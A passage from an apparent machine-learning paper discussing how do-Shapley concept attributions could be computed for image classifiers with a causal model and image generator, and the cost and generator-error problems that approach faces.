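Bjøru and colleagues come closest to computing do-Shapley values for images, but they calculate the probability that a change would alter the label and do not divide a score among the concepts. One could also use their SCM, generator and classifier to compute v(S) by setting the concepts in S to the person's values, sampling the other concepts from the SCM, generating an image for each sample and averaging the classifier's scores.

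With ten concepts and 100 samples for each coalition, one explanation could require about 100,000 generated images. FRA wouldn't help much, because most visible concepts affect the classifier's score directly. Many coalitions would also require rare combinations, such as a woman with a beard, which generators handle badly.

Generator error would also affect the total. If regenerating an image shifts every score by the same amount, the shift cancels out of each credit, because Shapley values depend only on differences between the scores of generated images. But the credits add up to the regenerated image's score minus the average. If the original image scores 0.90 and the regenerated one scores 0.84, the credits do not account for 0.06 of the original score.
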